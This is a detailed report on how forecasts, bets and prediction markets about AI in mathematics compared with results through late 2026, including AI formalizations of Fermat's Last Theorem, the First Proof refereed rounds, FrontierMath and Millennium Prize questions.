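The size of the stakes is unconfirmed, as is whether anyone accepted.

For the 2034 bet, the program is given a formal statement and a library of earlier theorems, so it does not have to translate anything. Progress had been slow but steady. Urban's first experiments on Mizar, in 2003, had proved about 14% of the theorems. In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (Muehlhauser 2013), Urban said the field's best-known result was still a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra.

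In slides for the Topos Institute in 2022, Urban gave success rates of 40–45% by 2016 and 60% on Mizar by 2021. *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving* (Urban, 2024) describes part of the work behind these rates, a loop on 57,880 Mizar problems in which a prover's successes train the program that guides its next attempts. A gain of 20 points in seven years would bring the rate to 80% in about 2028, six years early. However, the remaining lemmas are presumably harder, and it is unconfirmed whether the 60% run met the hardware condition.

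That condition now matters a great deal, because a large language model might easily pass 80% on modern chips but would be very slow on a computer from 2014. Urban probably underestimated what AI would be able to do, but the bet as written is still open.

The textbook bet looks even more cautious. Parsing a statement takes much less work than formalizing its proof, and AI systems have since written tens of thousands of statements for single projects, on subjects well beyond most master's courses. They can probably already parse half the statements in such textbooks, 13 years before the deadline. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has measured this on a representative set of textbooks, with people checking the meanings.

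### Buzzard's schedule and the Fermat markets

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Buzzard's project to formalize it started in October 2024 with £1 million from the EPSRC, a British public funder. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the funding ends in September 2029, and Richard Taylor, who helped Wiles complete his proof, planned a more modern route to the theorem. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, contribute to mathlib and produce a document to help people explore the modern proof.

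This was a plan for a mostly human project, not a forecast of what AI could do. Buzzard was more tentative about AI, saying in the news feature from the first half of 2026 that nymnympseudonym reposted that he had not yet seen an advance that would help his work. He thought it possible that some tool would quickly formalize the theorem within five years.

Buzzard had changed his mind by July, when he invited specialists to London to work on the project. New Scientist reported that 25 people took part and that the code doubled in one day, to more than 40,000 lines. Buzzard said AI had become so good that his instinct was to aim for something ten times better.

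Traders had several chances to bet on whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be formalized. Manifold's *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* has a deadline at the end of 2028 and requires a proof in Lean's main library or in a public repository that the Lean community has merged or accepted. The theorem's probability rose from 34% in May 2025 to 78% by 30 October. The market had at most 15 traders, so a couple of people could have caused the whole change.

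Manifold's *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* is stricter and requires the proof to be merged into mathlib itself by the end of the year. Its probability in May 2026 was 9%. Buzzard explained in the comments that a finished proof would almost certainly stay outside mathlib at first, because its maintainers have higher standards, and that large projects often contribute their basic facts but never the main theorem. The creator agreed that the question did not measure what traders wanted to know, but he kept the rule to be fair to people who had already bet.

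Manifold's *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* is a harder question. The modularity theorem links every elliptic curve with rational coefficients to a modular form, and Wiles proved enough of it to settle Fermat's Last Theorem. A formalization in any proof assistant counts, and it does not have to be merged. The market's probability was 65% in July 2025 and 74% that October.

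### The proof task in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader bet in December 2024. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. One is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

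The odds are 10:1. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Brundage said he was very confident, but the stakes alone don't prove it, as they would make sense only for someone at least 91% confident if this were an ordinary bet.

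The "arbitrary proofs" standard is impossible to meet if read literally, because some published proofs are wrong and others depend on long chains of papers that nobody has formalized. Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the task, and Marcus and Brundage added an easier version in which the AI must convert all of 20 papers from different fields. The papers may rely only on results in existing formal libraries or on a limited number of extra pages. The page limit was still to be announced, and a panel of judges has the final say.

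An AI can convert most papers and still fail a test that requires 20 out of 20. If it succeeds on each paper 95% of the time, independently, its chance of converting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It needs a success rate of 96.6% for an even chance. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* has a much easier standard, requiring only 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post on the preprint server arXiv that year. An AI that just met that standard would have about a 0.3% chance of converting 20 papers out of 20.

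Forecasters have been optimistic about the task itself. In December 2024, 127 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* gave an 85% chance of success before 2030. A month later, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed the task at 90%, but Brundage's chance of winning the whole bet at only 17%. The high odds for the task are compatible with the low odds for Brundage because the bet has an earlier deadline and includes tasks that are much harder to measure, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book.

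### Gauss, the prime number theorem and sphere packing

The prime number theorem gives x/ln x as the approximate number of primes up to a large x, and the strong version puts a tighter limit on the error. Kontorovich and Tao led a Lean project on the theorem and related results. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Kontorovich describes software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends to prove individual steps, and a five-day workshop where participants worked eight hours a day to finish the rest.

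In September 2025 Math, Inc. announced that Gauss had formalized the strong version. The company puts the result at about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. According to *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), people had first written a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small statements. Gauss wrote the Lean code for four of the files and adapted three others from the Kontorovich–Tao project.

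When Gauss failed on a step, it analyzed what had gone wrong. The step might be too large, the Lean statement might not match the blueprint, or the blueprint might be wrong. A mathematician then corrected the text or added intermediate statements. One fact about an antiderivative ended up with its own network of smaller lemmas.

Staff at Math, Inc. checked the critical Lean statements themselves. Rute gave the example of a system writing "1/2 < 1" without saying what kind of numbers these are. Lean then treats them as natural numbers, where 1/2 is 0. The statement is still easy to prove, but it is useless for a later step about fractions. Poiroux, who spoke for the company, confirmed that Gauss had made such mistakes a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas in later steps but sometimes used them, and people had to intervene.

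Rute reported that the work took about three weeks, compared with some 18 months for the original project. He also explained that this comparison overstates Gauss's advantage. Many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they worked, and experts such as Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison had probably formalized the ordinary theorem faster. Gauss also started with a plan and some of the volunteers' code.

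The sphere-packing results, which establish the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, are better evidence of what Gauss could do with less preparation. A team was already formalizing the 8-dimensional case and expected to need another six months with existing tools, according to Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss completed it, then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks from the original paper, searching the literature when necessary. The code grew from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines.

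The six-month estimate is useful because it came from people who knew exactly what work remained. But Math, Inc. reported it only after its own product had finished that work, and both the team's original wording and who checked the statements are unconfirmed. The 24-dimensional case was also not entirely new work, since its proof extends the method of the 8-dimensional one.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

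After Gauss's result in September 2025, Rute doubted that the same approach could yet scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. Gauss had needed only about 30 definitions, all basic, whereas the Fermat proof requires large new theories. He also joked that one of the mathematicians at Math, Inc. would first have to learn the proof. When Rute asked Buzzard how he would feel if the company formalized the theorem first, Buzzard answered, "I would be elated!"

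It took another 11 months, and Anthropic did it with a different system. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Claude used mathlib, followed Buzzard's blueprint for the opening steps, and adapted 106 files from his project and from an earlier one on special cases of the theorem.

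Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents, which are copies of Claude working in parallel, lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The 11 days apparently exclude these attempts, although about 7% of the final code, leaving out boilerplate, came from them. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that works like this:

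1. An agent posts a theorem statement to a shared graph, which records which theorems depend on which.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written, which caught several false ones early.
3. An agent proves the statement in a separate file, so that others can use the theorem without compiling its proof again.
4. The agents use the graph to choose what to prove next, and search plain-language descriptions for results they can reuse.

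The agents' own time estimates were far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. They had expected another ingredient, Ribet's level-lowering theorem, to take months of work, but they proved the case they needed by 17 August, a week after one agent had noted that estimate.

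The finished proof has about 13.4 million lines, over five times as many as mathlib. If it covers 2,000 printed pages of 40 lines each, Claude wrote about 170 lines of Lean for every line of ordinary text. (This ratio is called the de Bruijn factor, although researchers usually calculate it from compressed files.) Without generated boilerplate, which makes up about a fifth of the code, the ratio is about 130.

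Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and it passed. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he explains that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17. This is enough because the earlier project had already covered every odd prime below 37. Only 4 and the odd primes need proofs, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of them, and a solution for the multiple would also give one for the smaller exponent. The case of 4 is much easier.

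The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a check with comparator showed that it matches the version in mathlib. People could therefore trust the result without inspecting the 29,511 intermediate theorems.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Anthropic did not publish the cost, but it used about six billion output tokens, which would cost £1 million at about £167 per million tokens. The total would also include input tokens, staff and the failed attempts. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said the result "hardly caused a stir" because so much else had happened in AI and mathematics that summer.

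### How the forecasts compare with the results

| Forecast | When made | Deadline | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban: 80% of library lemmas proved automatically | 2014 | 2034 | Open; 60% on Mizar by 2021 |
| Urban: half of textbook statements parsed | 2014 | 2039 | Open; probably feasible already |
| Buzzard: Fermat reduced to results of the 1980s | 2024 | September 2029 | Claude proved the whole theorem three years early |
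| Manifold: Fermat in Lean's library or an accepted repository, 78% | October 2025 | End of 2028 | Very probably Yes |
| Manifold: Fermat merged into mathlib, 9% | May 2026 | End of 2026 | Very probably No |
| Manifold: full modularity theorem, 74% | October 2025 | May 2029 | Open |
| Metaculus: arbitrary proofs converted, 90% | January 2025 | End of 2029 | Open |
| Manifold: 75% of arXiv proofs converted, 83% | May 2026 | End of 2029 | Open |

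If Manifold resolves the 2028 question Yes, traders' surprise will be 1.6 bits at the May 2025 price and 0.4 bits at the October price. The word "accepted" leaves some room for dispute, but the code is public and Buzzard, a mathlib maintainer, has checked it.

Traders who bet on No in the 2026 market will probably win even though the theorem now has a complete Lean proof. Anthropic says its code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept", and Buzzard had already explained why a merge into Mathlib was unlikely. As with Polymarket's olympiad question, the price mostly measured how likely a particular body was to recognise the result.

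The modularity question remains open because Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Still, the 74% forecast now looks low, since the deadline is almost three years away. In 2020 Hartnett thought mathlib would probably need decades to reach the content of a research library. That may still be right for mathlib, which relies on human reviewers, but AI systems are already producing Lean proofs of research-level mathematics outside it.

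### Whether the speed carries over to unprepared papers

Kontorovich calls AI formalization with occasional human help "quasi-autoformalization", and said in Huschenbeth's thread that it would be enough for his purposes. Gauss's work on the prime number theorem fits that description, because mathematicians had divided the argument into small pieces and helped whenever the program failed. Gauss's speed therefore shows how fast AI can fill in a good plan, but not how fast it could have formalized the theorem from a textbook.

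Later projects needed much less preparation. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided GPT-5.6 Sol through a formal proof that relied on class field theory, a large subject in number theory whose known proofs are long. A year earlier, Buzzard had thought formalizing the global part of this theory was a fantasy. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while mathlib's 2.3 million lines had taken nine years. Buzzard ran the code in isolation and found that it did prove hard theorems in class field theory.

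Anthropic also ran a smaller test with three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The test is encouraging evidence about cost, though the length of the code and who checked the statement are unconfirmed.

All these examples are classic mathematics, which experts have explained and corrected for decades. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude followed a later exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor rather than Wiles's original paper. A recent paper may have no such exposition. Buzzard also complains that some papers in his field assume results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. To formalize such a paper, an AI would have to find the missing proofs as well as translate the existing ones.

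An autoformalization tool may also find that the text is wrong. In July Buzzard gave a tool from the company Logos some AI-written notes on a subject he needed for his Fermat project. The tool reported that one claim was false and supplied a counterexample. Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the notes. If one of the 20 papers in the Marcus–Brundage test contained a similar error, the judges would have to decide whether a refutation counts as a conversion.

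People also have more to check when a theorem's statement uses advanced definitions. For Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, published in August 2026, Buzzard's team wrote Lean statements for 50 recent theorems from a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, but did not formalize the proofs. The team first had to add many definitions to mathlib. Their work covered only about 20% of the papers the journal had published since 2020.

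Formalization has therefore stayed fast for famous mathematics without a human blueprint, but no one has yet run a fair test on ordinary recent papers. The 83% to 90% prices are the best public estimates, and the results since May 2026 are a good reason to raise them. The Marcus–Brundage version is less certain because its deadline is earlier and it requires 20 successes out of 20.

### Objections to machine-written Lean

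Gauss's proof of the strong prime number theorem impressed Lean users, but they had doubts about the code. Matthew Ballard said individual proofs were enormously long and asked how much memory more general statements could save. David Renshaw ran a program that looks for shorter proofs and found one lemma that duplicated another and two that followed immediately from results already in mathlib. Filippo Nuccio searched the files for the Lean keywords "structure" and "class", which programmers use to organise new concepts, and found neither. He thought a human team would have developed such concepts along the way.

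Alfredo Moreira-Rosa replied that this was a matter of instructions. In his experience with ordinary software, AI writes flat code by default but uses proper abstractions when someone gives it a list of standards. Ballard came to a similar view and suggested that experts could design the structures and let AI fill them in. Their replies are plausible for organisation within a project but less convincing for mathlib, where a definition has to suit uses that nobody has thought of yet. Buzzard said he was very unsure how well these systems would handle definitions in mathlib's style.

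Upkeep was another concern, because Lean and mathlib change constantly and old code stops working. Kim Morrison called the ability to repair proofs after an upgrade "a sine qua non" for taking part in the wider Lean ecosystem, and noted that Gauss's files already contained an error that would make them harder to upgrade. It is unconfirmed whether Math, Inc. carried out the upgrade she asked for.

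The Fermat proof has the same problems on a larger scale. Buzzard reports that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores, and that Lean can be sluggish even with 500 gigabytes of memory. But he told Anthropic that machine-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because the later parts of the proof depend on many layers of earlier ones. This answers the objection that AI code is useful only once, though it doesn't show that people outside the project can easily reuse the code.

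Rute valued both fast AI work and slow, careful human work, and suggested testing how easily others could clean up Gauss's code and add it to the original project. He also worried about the volunteers, who had taken on the prime number theorem partly to learn Lean and whose next project AI might finish before they could. Buzzard has continued his Fermat project. He still has to deliver to his funder the contributions to mathlib and a readable guide to the modern proof, which Claude did not formalize.

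## Mathematicians' predictions about AI and research mathematics

Claude could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by following proofs people had already written, but research mathematics requires new ones. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that AI would not match the best human papers by 2030. Eleven months later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him and notes that people generally see him as a sceptic who pushes back at hype.

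Litt made the bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments for training AI. Litt gave him 3:1 odds, so the bet favours Litt only if Besiroglu's chance of winning is below 25%. The amount they staked is unconfirmed.

### What counts as a paper at the top level

The fullest terms are on the Manifold market that Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, opened on the bet:

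- The best AI models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*.
- The AI must do new research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing power, with no adjustment for inflation.
- Litt decides the outcome.

Litt's summary sets a higher standard, the level of "the best few papers published in 2025". By one trader's count, the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so an average *Annals* paper could meet Besiroglu's wording but not Litt's. The $100,000 was their rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper.

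Litt explained in the comments that the AI must be able to do this repeatedly, though traders should also expect a Yes if an AI by itself proved something like the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) before 2030. He also anticipated that models might write great papers in some parts of number theory and fail in others. He intends to give Besiroglu the win in an unclear case, which reduces the conflict of interest in judging his own bet.

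Traders put Besiroglu's chances at 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. The April price looks low, because by then the judge had said publicly that he expected to rule against himself. Some traders had other worries, and one feared that a company might claim a success and hide how much its mathematicians had helped.

### Litt's reasons before and after

In a July 2025 comment that Willison quotes, Litt pointed out that good research takes months or years, far longer than an olympiad problem. He listed obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, that also stop AI from doing many other jobs.

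In a podcast that Epoch AI published in January 2026, he said that models could apply known techniques reliably, but that he had not seen one invent a technique, make an interesting definition or show taste in choosing questions. When he asked them for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He also said that people learn about a new mathematical object by playing with examples until they "make friends with it", whereas a model would need expensive retraining to become familiar with it in the same way.

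Even so, he now thought 25% was a little low, mainly because of "vibes". He had also come to think the bet was a poor test of whether AI is better than people at research. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year, far more often than he does, but they could not necessarily prove his theorems. Similarly, an AI could write excellent papers and there could still be plenty for people to do.

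Expecting to lose means putting the probability of losing above 50%, so his estimate apparently doubled soon after the podcast came out, although he described the change as slow. Between the two estimates, a group of mathematicians published a new test of AI on research questions.

### First Proof and Litt's forecast

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues shared ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk, so a model couldn't find them in its training data or on the internet. One question was, roughly, whether every network contains a fairly large group of points that are only weakly linked to each other. The team posted encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and released the solutions on 13 February 2026.

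The questions were mostly lemmas (small steps in larger papers), and many were not important enough to publish on their own. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they were testing only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and developed the concepts.

Litt said he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models and would have been very surprised by ten. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five proofs by the OpenAI model and six by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Litt told the magazine that the performance was better than he had expected.

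His prediction was too low for AI in general but about right for the public models he had specified. When the organisers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's better result came from a model still in training.

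The February results are weak evidence of what AI could do alone. OpenAI's staff worked with mathematicians during the week, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". He had counted six solutions as probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. Nobody formally graded the answers, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

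### The refereed rounds

For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave each of the four systems 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times to develop and check a proof.

Thirty experts then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that another expert could fix it without further review. A correct proof passed even if the writing or citations were terrible, so a pass did not mean a journal would accept it.

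| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| How mathematicians judged the answers | Informal discussion | Blind refereeing | Blind refereeing |
| Best system | 6 of 10, one disputed | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| One query to OpenAI's best public model | Unconfirmed | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

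ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, was the best system in June and October. First Proof (2026) reports that it cost $1,888 for the ten problems in October, compared with $36 for querying GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, once per problem. Between them, the five systems solved every problem. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, made major errors in all its answers. Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable because each round had new problems, but the proofs got longer as the scores rose.

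The mathematicians who supplied the June problems also recorded their expectations beforehand. Richard Schwartz had adapted his recent proof about paper Möbius bands so that no AI could simply quote the result. He thought a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the new version fairly quickly, but one who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. His expectation held up well. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his argument, and one copied parts almost line by line without citing him. One system's construction in the second half of its proof surprised the referees, but the main idea was Schwartz's.

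Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated a 60–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI would find the right answer and construction for their problem on matroids, which are abstract models of dependence. They gave a 40–50% chance that it would clearly and correctly verify that the construction worked. Seven problems had a passing solution, two more had one that needed major revisions, and the only complete failure was on a different problem, so at least one system had a potentially viable approach to theirs. It is unconfirmed whether any system's solution to it passed.

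### FrontierMath and Tao's forecast

Most earlier tests did not ask for proofs. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, contains several hundred problems that take specialists hours or days. The answers are whole numbers or formulas, so a program can check them. When FrontierMath appeared, Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years. Timothy Gowers thought that even one correct answer was well beyond the AI of the time, but this was not a forecast.

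Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. At the time, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Tao's forecast was therefore too cautious. Even the hardest tier, which did not exist when he made his remark, was no longer difficult for AI 22 months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. But wrong answer keys can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the problems in the original tier had wrong answer keys, a model able to solve everything would still have scored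 about 58%.

One host of Epoch AI's podcast had come closer by extending the trend in scores, guessing that models would probably saturate FrontierMath by the end of the following year. Litt replied that this was "somehow not relevant" to whether AI could find interesting new mathematics.

He argued that such benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. A person who needs an unfamiliar result has to guess that it might be true, then prove it or look for it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model trained on most of the literature may already have the result. Busy mathematicians also tend to write problems they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough. In the worst case, the problem only requires the model to understand a difficult paper and put numbers into its formula.

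Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had some evidence for this. The people who write FrontierMath problems rate them for the background knowledge, execution and creativity they need. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and other models did worse on problems with high ratings for background or execution, but the creativity rating made no difference. Either creative problems were no harder for the models, or, as Litt and Burnham thought, the problems did not really test creativity in a system with that much knowledge.

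A numerical answer also leaves out the proof, its explanation and any credit to earlier work. A month after scoring 97.6% on Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra solved only seven of First Proof's ten problems, and referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. The two tests use different problems, so the gap does not precisely measure what FrontierMath leaves out. Abouzaid and colleagues also note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, which is another reason to give more weight to tests on unseen questions.

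### Gowers in 2000 and Tao in 2023

Gowers had made a much longer-term forecast in 2000, in an essay that asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He expected computers to become better than people at proving theorems during the century. Within two or three decades, he imagined, mathematicians would try out ideas in conversation with a computer that knew the standard techniques and could reject bad suggestions. Mathematicians in 2026 routinely use chatbots this way, within the time he predicted. His forecast about proving theorems still has 73 years to run, but the results of 2026 suggest that he allowed far more time than necessary.

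In 2023 Tao made a forecast for a much closer date, saying he expected that the AI of 2026, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Traders on Manifold were less confident about a similar milestone. In mid-December 2025 they gave a 25% chance that AI would contribute as much as a co-author to a real research paper before 2026.

By October 2026 AI was clearly capable of a co-author's share of the work. In June one system had solved a problem on random processes that had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. Tao's word "trustworthy" is harder to defend. The June referees often found proofs that gave routine steps in careful detail but justified the hardest step by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A co-author who did this would need constant checking. The October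 round penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to admit failure, but GPT-6 Astra still missed three problems. Tao's forecast is right if "used properly" is read generously to include a mathematician checking everything, and otherwise it was too optimistic.

### Whether abilities are still uneven

Litt suggested in the podcast thinking of a model as one mathematician, very good at some problems and bad at others. He thought models were strong at inequalities and at problems where writing code helps, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. Because there are only three or four leading models, all rather similar, he expected much less variety among them than among thousands of people. Earlier results were also mixed. In 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine. It slightly improved on the best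 known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

First Proof showed the same unevenness in the first half of 2026. In February, OpenAI's and Google's systems each solved several problems that the other could not, which surprised Lauren Williams, one of the organisers. In June, no system made real progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth, though he had probably spent only about two weeks on it as a young researcher, using a third of his working time. The problem on random processes had taken people much longer. As Litt had warned, human effort was a poor guide to how difficult a problem would be for AI.

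By October the differences between fields looked smaller, since each problem had at least one correct solution. The hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI released that month also covered most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, fully solving 63% of the 372 and solving special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples. This matters because Gowers, though impressed by the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, had pointed out that a counterexample is not a grand theory.

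Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model made no claim on about 91% of the problems, and it is unconfirmed whether those failures were concentrated in particular fields.

AI still seems much better at proving statements than at other parts of research. Even ProofCouncil got negative average scores for exposition on about a third of its answers in October. Nobody has measured how much worse AI is at choosing questions and building theories, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring this. So it is still reasonable to think, as Litt does, that AI could win the bet without being better than people at research as a whole.

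### How close Besiroglu is to winning

The $100,000 limit no longer looks like an obstacle. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, though Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid for and failed to solve. Litt called the results "a big deal". The October release, with 372 results from 4,000 attempts, allows a rough estimate that includes failures. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about $1,100 to $10,800. Even if only one success in ten were good enough for the *Annals*, each paper would cost about $11,000 to $108,000, which is mostly within the limit.

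AI can also reach the quality the bet requires. In May Gowers said he would have recommended that the *Annals* accept an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős if a person had submitted it. Besiroglu still needs a series of number theory papers at that level, with enough disclosure for Litt to see that the AI worked alone. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. More than three years remain, so Litt is probably right that he will lose, though he earlier put the chance at 25%.

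His exception for the Riemann hypothesis could end the bet sooner. In early December 2026, headlines on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reported that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had posted a Lean proof of the hypothesis. In January, Litt had given about a 15% chance that an existing approach to the hypothesis would work within ten years. He had also predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, including the hypothesis, on its own in that time. It is unconfirmed how much of the work Alpöge did, whether experts have accepted that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and whether Litt has conceded.

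## Platform questions on AI proving famous open problems

Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A year earlier, 21 forecasters on Metaculus had given a median date of December 2059 for a proof.

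The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, by Grigori Perelman, who declined the money. Forecasting platforms have run many questions on whether an AI would solve another of the problems. The questions differ on how much people may help and who has to accept the proof, so the results of autumn 2026 satisfy only some of them.

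### What forecasters expected before September 2026

isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) asks who will solve the next problem, whenever that happens. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. A disproof counts, as does a proof that the problem is undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms cannot settle it. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* allows any solver.

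Manifold's largest question of this kind was *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Another, *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, requires mathematicians to credit the AI as the principal solver, a peer-reviewed journal to publish the solution, and the mathematical community to accept it, but doesn't require recognition by the Clay Institute.

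| Question | Forecasters or traders | Dated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: an AI solves the next problem | 223, later 230 | 40% in December 2024, 38% in November 2025 |
| Metaculus: an AI working independently, with peer review | 14, then 16, then 20 | Median of December 2033 in January 2025, July 2036 in July, June 2035 in November |
| Metaculus: any solver, date | 61 | Median of September 2031 in November 2025 |
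| Metaculus: any solver before 2028 | 182 | 58% by January 2025 |
| Manifold: an AI before 2030 | 173 | 31% in July 2025 |
| Manifold: an AI before 2032 | 10 | 39% in May 2025 |
| Manifold: superhuman problem-solving before 2030 | 87 | 19% in October 2025 |

Some of these forecasts contradict each other. The 61 Metaculus forecasters put only a quarter of the probability before October 2028, so they can't have agreed with the 58% that another group on the same site gave to a solution before 2028. (The 58% question had already closed by January 2025, and its forecast may be much older than that.)

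Two Manifold markets have titles that differ only in capitalization. In July 2025, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31% for 2025–2029, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55%. A trader could have spent 76 by buying Yes for 31 in the first and No for 45 in the second, and would have collected 100 if both markets resolved the same way. Each market had only about 50 traders, and apparently none of them had closed the gap.

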